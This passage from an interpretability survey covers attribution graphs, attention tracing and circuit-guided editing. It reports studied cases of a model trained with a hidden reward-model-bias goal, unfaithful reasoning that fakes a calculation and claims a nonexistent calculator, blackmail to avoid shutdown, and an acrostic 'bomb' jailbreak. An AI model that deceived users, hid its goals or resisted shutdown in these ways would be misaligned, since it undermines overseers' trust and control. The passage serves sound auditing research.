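A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) imitates all of a model's MLPs together, whereas an ordinary transcoder imitates only one. Each CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the reconstructed MLP output at that layer and every later one. Models often repeat or strengthen the same information over many layers, and a single CLT feature can represent all of those steps.

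Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ and y_ℓ the output of the MLP there. The CLT first computes how active its features are at that layer. It then reconstructs the MLP's output from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_k→ℓ a_k, for k = 1 to ℓ

The encoder matrix E_ℓ measures how strongly the stream points in each feature's direction. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix D_k→ℓ contains what each feature from layer k adds to the output at layer ℓ.

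Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖², over all layers

sparsity loss = λ Σ tanh(c · ‖d_i‖ · a_i), over all features

Here a_i is the activation of feature i, and d_i is its decoder vectors concatenated into one vector. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off near 1, so the sparsity loss is roughly a count of the active features. The constant c sets how quickly it levels off, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

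The largest CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a lower error, 11.5%, with only 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token.

### The replacement model and its error nodes

A replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of the MLPs. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so errors can build up. With the largest dictionary, the replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time. The test was fairly hard, because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a replacement that disagrees with the original half the time can't serve as an account of it.

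Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt, with three changes:

1. They freeze the attention patterns, so that each head attends exactly where it did in the original run.
2. They freeze the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations.
3. They add back the difference between each MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction. In the graph, these differences appear as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs or interpretation of their own.

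The local replacement model matches the original model's output exactly, however poor its features are, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. The faithfulness score used for circuits of heads and MLPs would therefore always be perfect here, and could not be used to judge the features.

Ameisen and colleagues instead measure how much of the influence in a graph comes from features rather than error nodes. Their replacement score is higher when explanations are complete from input to output, while their completeness score also counts partial explanations. For one example prompt, the CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness. A graph built from separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

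### Edge weights and pruning

With attention and rescaling frozen, features affect one another linearly. The weight of the edge from a source feature s to a later target feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ→t e_t, for each layer ℓ from that of s to the one before t

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s,ℓ is the vector it writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ→t describes how the residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry information from layer ℓ to the target. Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and writes at two layers, contributing 0.3 and 0.1 to the target per unit of activation. The edge weight is then 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. The target's input before the threshold is the sum of its incoming edge weights.

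Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. They multiply the weights along each path and add up the paths. If A is the matrix of rescaled weights, the total influence between every pair of nodes is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

For example, suppose feature P supplies half of feature Q's input, and Q supplies 60% of the output node's input. P's influence on the output through Q is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If P also supplies 20% of the output node's input directly, its total influence is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

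By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500, while the share of the behaviour explained falls by about 20%. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, the trade-off was as follows:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
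|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruned graphs often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers manually group features with similar roles into "supernodes" and draw a simple diagram of the groups they find most important. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method was good enough. They deliberately don't measure the final diagrams' faithfulness (how much of the behaviour they explain), because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that merely indicate that a prompt is about arithmetic.

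### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". According to the graph, it got there as follows:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, and "capital" activates features for capitals.
2. The Dallas features activate features for Texas.
3. The capital features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities.
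4. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

The researchers tested this by suppressing groups of features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that it uses the state as an intermediate step.

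### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of these confirmations are less informative than they look. The weight of a direct edge comes from the model's own weights, so with attention frozen, suppressing the source will almost certainly weaken the target as predicted. The more informative test is whether the effects continue correctly through later features to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs on 20 prompts by ablating every feature in each graph. For each pair of features, they compared the influence of one on the other in the graph with the measured effect. The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.72, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features influence which others most.

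A broader test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The effects differed considerably more over the following layers, especially in size. Larger dictionaries reconstructed the activations more accurately but did slightly worse on this test, so adding features doesn't automatically make the mechanism more faithful.

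The researchers also had some freedom in how they ran their experiments. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output, because setting them to zero had too little effect. They usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

On an addition problem, the graph matched the model's behavior only roughly. For 36 + 59, Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two paths appear to be real, but the graph did not predict the exact result.

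The cross-layer design can also hide steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from separate transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in the first layer. The longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph left out. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph is easier to read but mechanistically unfaithful, like the CLTs that researchers trained on a network with known workings.

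### Why most prompts gave no clear account

Attention causes many of the failures. Asked what year the Second World War ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered "B" because it had attended to the "B" in the prompt. The attention pattern was frozen, so the graph could not show why Haiku attended to B and therefore could not explain how it chose the answer.

Error nodes can also hide the important steps. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people who try to get past safeguards often use unusual text, which dictionaries reconstruct poorly.

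Graphs normally include only active features, so they don't show why a feature stayed inactive. To find out why a model failed to refuse a request, researchers have to guess which refusal features should have been active and add them to the graph.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. Two graphs can therefore show the same mechanism with different features, which makes it hard to tell how far an explanation generalises.

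### A hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a variant of Claude that other researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training data included invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's responses during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models favour recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to act on some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to act on biases that appeared only in the documents, such as a preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

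Lindsey's team trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model. In ordinary text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the invented research or the biases. But it was also active in all 100 short questions and statements that the researchers formatted as conversations with an assistant, and in only one of them without that formatting. The model had apparently linked the biases to its role as an assistant.

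Suppressing this and related features made the biased behaviour much less frequent:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | 48% | 12% |
| Advising the user to call 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |

When the user asked for the best soup ingredient, by contrast, the answer "chocolate" came mainly from ordinary cooking features with no link to the bias features. The researchers had trained this habit directly, and it seems to have developed its own pathway in the model. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a developer who removed the general goal could easily leave some trained habits in place.

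These experiments show that a graph can connect a hidden goal to specific responses. Because the researchers knew the goal in advance, the experiments didn't test whether graphs would reveal an unknown one. A separate blind auditing game tested whether teams could discover this goal.

### Written reasoning that hides the calculation

In another experiment, a user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5. The graph showed that features for the suggested 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 activated a feature for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. The model had worked backwards from the user's answer while presenting its reasoning as a calculation. Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved the model's answer for the cosine away from 0.8.

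When the researchers changed the answer in the user's hint, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the new answer. When the problem required the square root of 0.64, which the model can work out, it gave the right answer regardless of the hint. This test doesn't require looking inside the model, and it would have exposed the hint's influence. The graph also showed the steps by which the hint produced 0.8, but it could not show why the model used the hint at all, since that depends on attention.

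Without a hint, Haiku claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues note that the model might have done one that their method missed. If a safety audit using these graphs found nothing wrong, they would treat that as only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

One graph led to a new prediction about a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards. The prompt spelled out "bomb" with the first letters of other words. Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph linked the refusal to features that respond to a new sentence, which suggested that the jailbreak would work better without sentence breaks. When the researchers told the model not to use punctuation, the jailbreak did become somewhat more effective. However, further tests showed that the key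 part of the mechanism ran through attention, which the graph did not cover.

### Tracing attention

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, introduced a way to explain where heads attend. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions: the query position, where the head is working, and the key position, which it might attend to. Writing both streams as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

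score = Σ a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W v_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i and u_i are the activation and direction of a query feature, b_j and v_j are those of a key feature, and W contains the head's query and key weights. If the two activations are 2 and 3 and the directions interact with a strength of 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads carried each edge. The number of possible chains of heads between two CLT features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer. But this makes edges through the MLPs nonlinear, so their weights may apply only to inputs very close to the original prompt.

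On the question about the Second World War, the new method found "correct answer" features on the text of option B. These interacted with features at the end of the prompt that represent the need for a multiple-choice answer, which made the relevant heads attend to B. The researchers tested this account by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to a wrong option. The work extends Lieberum and colleagues' account of Chinchilla by identifying features that mark an answer as correct, but error nodes hid most of how the model computes those features.

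When Haiku judges whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads attend to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others do so if it doesn't. Unexpectedly, the model does not seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the stated one. Replacing "yellow" features with "red" ones in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads appeared to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

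Self-repair was a problem here too. To stop Haiku from repeating the name "Sally" after "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads, probably because later heads compensated for the changes. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, they had to intervene on fewer than half as many.

### Wrong answers under harm pressure

The best example of attention tracing on a safety behaviour is a preliminary study in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025). The researchers wrote 129 questions with two possible answers and paired each with a statement that the user intended to do harm. Adding the statement reduced Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%, and the model gave wrong answers instead of openly refusing.

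The team first checked whether the model still represented the right answer. The "correct answer" feature was weaker than before, but it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the heads that normally select the answer no longer reliably attended to the right option. This ruled out the possibility that these heads selected correctly and a later component reversed the selection.

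The graph pointed to a feature the researchers call "refuse and redirect". In other conversations, it is active when the assistant declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. On the harm-pressure questions, it interacted with harm-detection features to lower the attention scores. For a typical answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.

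Suppressing the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%. Changing it only in the query inputs of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature acts through attention. The evidence for the role of harm detection is weaker. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the right answer did not consistently help, although strengthening it on the wrong answer raised accuracy to 81%. Error terms also interacted with the refusal feature in ways the researchers could not explain.

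An accuracy of 48.1% is close to chance on two-option questions. A model that consistently chose the wrong answer to mislead the user would score near zero, so the results look more like disrupted attention than a deliberate strategy. This matters to a developer who sees only the wrong answers and must decide whether the model is deceiving users. The circuit also includes a feature that developers can examine when a model gives bad answers without refusing. But suppressing that feature could weaken a safeguard, and the study does not compare it with the simpler steering vectors for refusal that other researchers had already found.

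### Choosing which feature to steer

Graphs often contain several features that look alike but affect the model differently. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most and the tokens it directly promotes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether a feature's connections to later features are a better guide.

The prompt "What is the color of grass?" activated two features that both seemed to represent green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The first connected to features for naming colours. The second connected to features for the numerical codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it did change the answer when the prompt asked for the code for green.

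Finding such connections takes some care. The virtual weight V_ij measures how strongly the output of feature i matches what a later feature j reads, and it is the same on every prompt. With millions of features sharing the residual stream, many large weights connect features that are never active together. The team therefore used a weighted version:

weighted connection = V_ij × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

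E is the average over many texts, so a pair of features that is never active together gets a score of zero. This removes meaningless connections but can also remove important ones. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so their link also scores zero. Refusals and other safety behaviours may depend on such links.

For the main test, the team assembled ten groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features by how likely each was to be that one. A normalised rank of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

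| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
| Texts and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The usual descriptions were barely better than guessing. Adding downstream features helped, but a score of 0.355 in a group of five still means the right feature ranked between second and third on average. Ten groups is also a small sample.

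The team also applied the idea to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a test where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Of several features related to desperation, only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. The team checked this prediction by strengthening each feature, and only that one made the model blackmail. Researchers can easily steer every feature when there are so few candidates, so downstream connections would save more work in an audit with hundreds.

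### Larger models and the cost of tracing them

Other groups can now build these graphs on open models. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) described an open-source library that supported models with up to 14 billion parameters. By May 2026, the library's list included per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The largest model on the list with a cross-layer transcoder was GPT-OSS 20B. Researchers can therefore generate graphs for models of this size, but they still have to test whether the graphs are faithful.

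The interpretability company Goodfire repeated the method on GPT-2 small. Its *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* reports that the CLT revealed interesting structure but may break a computation down differently from other methods. Open tools for tracing attention are available for smaller models. For example, Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, offers graphs with attention features for Qwen3 1.7B.

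Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a frontier model released in 2026, that it experimented with attribution graphs during the alignment assessment. Anthropic has therefore applied the method to at least one model far more capable than Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside sparse autoencoder features and other interpretability tools.

Training the dictionary is the main computing cost. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost for two open models:

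| Model | Features | Training tokens | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 3,844 hours |

The compute needed to train a CLT grows quickly with model size, because larger models have longer vectors and need more features and training data, and each feature has a separate decoder for every later layer. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each training token, which reproduces both estimates to within about 6%. For a model with 126 layers and vectors of 16,384 numbers, a CLT with as many features and training tokens as Haiku's largest would have about 32 trillion parameters and need roughly 1.7 million GPU-hours to train. More efficient software could reduce this considerably, and a frontier developer could afford it. But 30 million features left an error of more than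 20% in Haiku, so a larger model would probably need more features.

Developers train each dictionary once, but reading graphs takes time for every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained analyst can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 summary of the research, gives a figure of a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. At one to two hours per output token, reading the graphs for a 1,000-token response would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, so analysts have to either examine only a few tokens or automate much of the reading.

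## Editing a model through its circuits

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the bias features in the Claude variant with a hidden goal, its biased behaviour became much rarer, but only while they kept intervening. A developer who wants to repair a model needs a lasting change that leaves the rest of the model working. Such edits also test the circuit that guides them. The forum post *Poking and editing the circuits* explains that changing a component inside the circuit should change the behaviour, while changing one outside it should not. Circuit-guided edits have succeeded in several experiments, but edits made elsewhere have often worked about as well.

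### Removing gender from a classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features a year before Anthropic published its attribution graphs. It used Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each node in a circuit is either a feature or an error term. A gradient-based method estimates each node's effect on the output, and the circuit keeps the nodes with the largest effects.

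They first tried this on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing between "is" and "are". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because a single error node can carry far more information than a neuron. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

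Their editing method, SHIFT, removes unwanted signals from a classifier. They used Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, and trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every answer right by detecting gender. SHIFT then works as follows:

1. Find the features that affect the classifier's accuracy on the biased data. This circuit had 67 features.
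2. Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the profession. Marks and colleagues judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. In the table, the gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the group where it did worst.

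| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

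The concept bottleneck probe classifies a text by its similarity to a list of concepts. The two rows with gender labels had an advantage over SHIFT because the researchers used the balanced data to pick the units that mattered most for gender. SHIFT still matched or beat both. With further training, it performed almost as well as a classifier that had never seen biased data. The researchers also tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

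SHIFT used the circuit only as a shortlist of features. The person judged each feature separately, and the edit didn't use the connections between them. The experiment also involved only one circuit, so it can't show whether a more faithful one would have worked better.

A much simpler method may be enough for this task. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that the task is too easy to validate SHIFT because individual words reveal gender. The post describes a classifier, built on a different model, that was trained on the biased data with gender-related words removed. It reached 92.7% accuracy on unbiased data, compared with 89% for a classifier trained on unbiased data.

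But a developer can delete the right words only if they already know that gender is the problem, whereas someone reading through the features might discover it. Marks and colleagues put the bias into the training data themselves, so their experiment did not test whether reading the features would reveal an unknown bias. Later attempts to remove dangerous knowledge by suppressing sparse autoencoder features went poorly.

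### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

Other editing methods change the model's weights. ROME, for example, replaces one fact with another by altering a single MLP weight matrix. Its designers used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit for a given fact.

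Causal tracing starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", for which the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers and measure the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that returns. If the probability rises to 0.46, the tracing effect is about 0.5. A large effect suggests that those layers carry the fact.

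Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. They used ROME to replace each right answer with a false one, for example changing the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid from Spain to Sweden. They repeated every edit at nine layers. They scored each edit by how much the false answer's probability rose, as a share of the largest possible rise.

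If causal tracing shows where to edit, edits should score higher where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, which ROME edits by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, so edits there tended to score slightly lower when the effect was larger. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

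ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for causal tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing also explained little in settings where scores could vary more. They tried four editing methods and five goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. On average, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores, and the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

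The link between tracing results and editing success was clearest when the edit trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which closely copies the set-up of causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact, but only some do. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a change in one place can override information from another. Suppose layers 15 to 17 together add 3 to the logit of "Spain". An edit at layer 6 that raises the logit of "Sweden" by 5 changes the answer, even though layers 15 to 17 still contribute the same amount. Causal tracing shows where information travels in a normal run, which may not be where an edit has the most effect. Hase and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they note that layers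 are not interchangeable in general, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is right. Wang and Veitch (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by searching for the best possible edit at each location. In one example where edits had seemed to confirm the location of a behaviour, the best edits at random locations could change that behaviour as effectively as retraining the full model.

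### Making an edit harder to undo

An edited model may give the new answer to one prompt and still contain the old fact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed et al., 2024) argues that where an edit is made matters more if the change must hold under other prompts or further training.

Earlier research divides factual recall into two stages. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLPs look up the athlete's sport and add it to the representation of the name. Later components extract the sport and turn it into an answer. Causal tracing and attribution patching rank components by their effect on the output, so they tend to favour components in the extraction stage. Editing those components may leave the sport in the model's earlier activations, and a different prompt could still elicit it.

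Guo and colleagues studied Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose steeply. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma 7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they edited components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching or at random, and also trained the whole model.

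All the edits did about equally well on the original prompt. Averaged over the three models, harder tests gave different results:

- On multiple-choice questions, the lookup edits led the models to choose the new sport far more often, by more than 40 percentage points over any other choice of components.
- The researchers retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the forgotten information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits.
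- Probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing. They did so least often after lookup edits.

Another test was meant to make a model forget every basketball player's sport but remember other athletes' sports. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards, including on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark.

| Components trained | Basketball, original prompt | Basketball, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
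|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 100.0% | 60.2% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Random | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

After the edit guided by attribution patching, the model seemed to have lost all knowledge of basketball but still answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the whole model did much better and came fairly close to the lookup edit. Knowing the mechanism therefore helped mainly by preventing a bad choice of components. The random edit barely worked even on the original prompt, but the researchers had reused a learning rate tuned for causal tracing, and the best rate depended heavily on which components they trained.

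The evidence on relearning is also weaker than the gap between 63% and 20% suggests. Guo and colleagues describe the whole-model, all-MLP and random edits as "competitive" with the lookup edits on that test. The other tasks did not distinguish between the edits. When every basketball player had been reassigned to golf, retraining on half of them restored the rest whichever edit had been used, since the players all shared one answer. With a more varied set of facts, no more than 7% returned after any edit. The retraining lasted only 20 iterations, far fewer than the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood.

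The lookup components also make up a very coarse circuit. For 16 of the more varied facts, they contained about 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers left out attention heads that seemed to affect the lookup.

Even so, the failure of attribution patching here is a reason to care about mechanistic faithfulness as well as the usual faithfulness score. Like that score, attribution patching measures only effects on the output. For the varied facts, the components selected by attribution patching included 60% of the MLP parameters involved in extraction but only 9% of those involved in lookup. Using an account of the intermediate steps to choose components produced a more robust edit.

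### Comparisons with random and gradient-chosen locations

An edit can also fail by damaging abilities that share components with the target. *GKnow* (2026) examined how models with 7 and 8 billion parameters use gender stereotypes and factual information about gender. One circuit, found on prompts where the model infers gender from a stereotype, also scored well on prompts where a pronoun gives the gender, even higher than the circuit found for pronouns. Disabling it to reduce bias could therefore make the model worse at understanding pronouns. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that the standard tests of necessity and sufficiency provide little evidence of whether a circuit is specific to one task.

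*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the shared components. It finds one circuit for the knowledge to remove and another for the abilities to keep, then treats both as networks of logic gates. Suppose the unwanted answer appears if neuron A or neuron B is on, while a useful ability needs both B and C. Removing the answer means switching off both A and B, but the ability needs B on. So A is safe to change, C should stay the same, and B is in conflict. In real circuits, an automatic solver sorts the neurons into these groups. The researchers then train neurons like A only to forget, and neurons like B to forget while preserving the useful abilities.

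CLUE was tested on two models with 7 billion parameters each, using questions about cyberattacks and biological threats as well as harmful requests. Models edited with CLUE forgot more of the targeted knowledge and kept more of their other abilities than models edited with four other methods for choosing what to edit, including one based on gradients. CLUE also uses its own two-stage training, which makes it harder to credit the improvement to the circuits alone.

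*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) chose neurons by attribution and altered their weights in a single step, without further training. The edited models refused hateful and criminal requests but kept their accuracy on harmless ones. As a stricter control, the paper also tested changing random neurons in the same layers. This did not work, so the choice of neurons mattered. However, two attribution methods chose largely different neurons and both sets worked, so a successful set of components need not be the only one, as with the many circuits for XOR.

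Which weights change can also matter less than how many. Seth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on 500 yes-or-no questions while updating only 30% of its heads and MLPs. Its accuracy rose from 41.3% to between 65.3% and 69.7% when they picked the 30% with circuit methods, and to between 65.7% and 66.7% when they picked it at random. Across 16 combinations of model and selection method, the components picked by the method did 0.1 percentage points worse on average than random ones.

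Both kinds of partial training also preserved the model's general language ability better than training all the weights. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better, started at 11.05 and rose to at most 14.1 after partial training, compared with between 14.2 and 22.0 after full training. Freezing 70% of the components limited the increase regardless of which components were frozen.

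Which parameters are trained may matter more in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards instead of example answers. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) uses a small add-on to the model with about 20 million parameters, and compares training 10,000 of them chosen by their gradients with training 10,000 chosen at random. The choice made the most difference under reinforcement learning. The paper calls the chosen parameters a circuit, but they are a ranked list, and the paper doesn't explain how they work together.

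### Whether a higher faithfulness score predicts a better edit

These comparisons test whether circuits are better than other guides, but not whether a more faithful circuit is a better guide than a less faithful one. No published study appears to vary the faithfulness of circuits while keeping their size fixed and then edit the model through each of them, though two studies come close.

Chen and colleagues found that edits based on more faithful circuits led to more forgetting. But those circuits were also denser, so the edits changed more of the model. These larger edits might have removed more knowledge even if the circuits had been no more faithful.

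Seth and colleagues compared faithfulness scores with the results of compressing a model. In their pruning test, methods with higher patching scores tended to preserve less accuracy (rank correlation −0.78). However, some of those methods rank weights without looking for a circuit.

They also tested quantization, which stores most weights less precisely to save memory, and used the selection methods to choose which components to keep at full precision. The patching score did not reliably predict how much accuracy remained, with a correlation of 0.23. The score from setting other components to zero did better, at 0.73, perhaps because rounding errors resemble zero ablation more than swapping in activations from another prompt. The 0.73 correlation is based on only nine averages. If it holds up, a faithfulness score may help predict an edit's effect on accuracy when the ablation used to compute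 the score resembles the edit.

Another obstacle is that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a given piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using an attribution method to define the right location would be circular, because a second method could score well just by agreeing with the first. It instead provides models whose developers chose in advance which parameters would store certain information. Researchers can use these models to check whether an unlearning method changes the right parameters, although knowledge in an ordinary model may be much less localized.

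## Models trained to have small circuits

Most of the circuits described so far came from models that weren't trained to be readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make small language models readable by training them with almost every weight set to zero. They then searched the models for the few parts that each task needs. Some of the resulting circuits are small enough to draw in full. A replication three months later found that the same kind of search can also produce small, readable circuits that misrepresent the model.

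### Training with almost every weight at zero

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the residual stream, where a channel is one number in the stream's vector. Limiting each neuron to a few connections discourages superposition, because the model has to use those connections sparingly.

Gao and colleagues trained models with an architecture close to GPT-2's on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept usually fell from 100% to its final value over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models it ended at about one weight in 1,000. A zeroed weight could become nonzero again if a later update made it large enough. They also limited nonzero activations to about a quarter of the total at each point.

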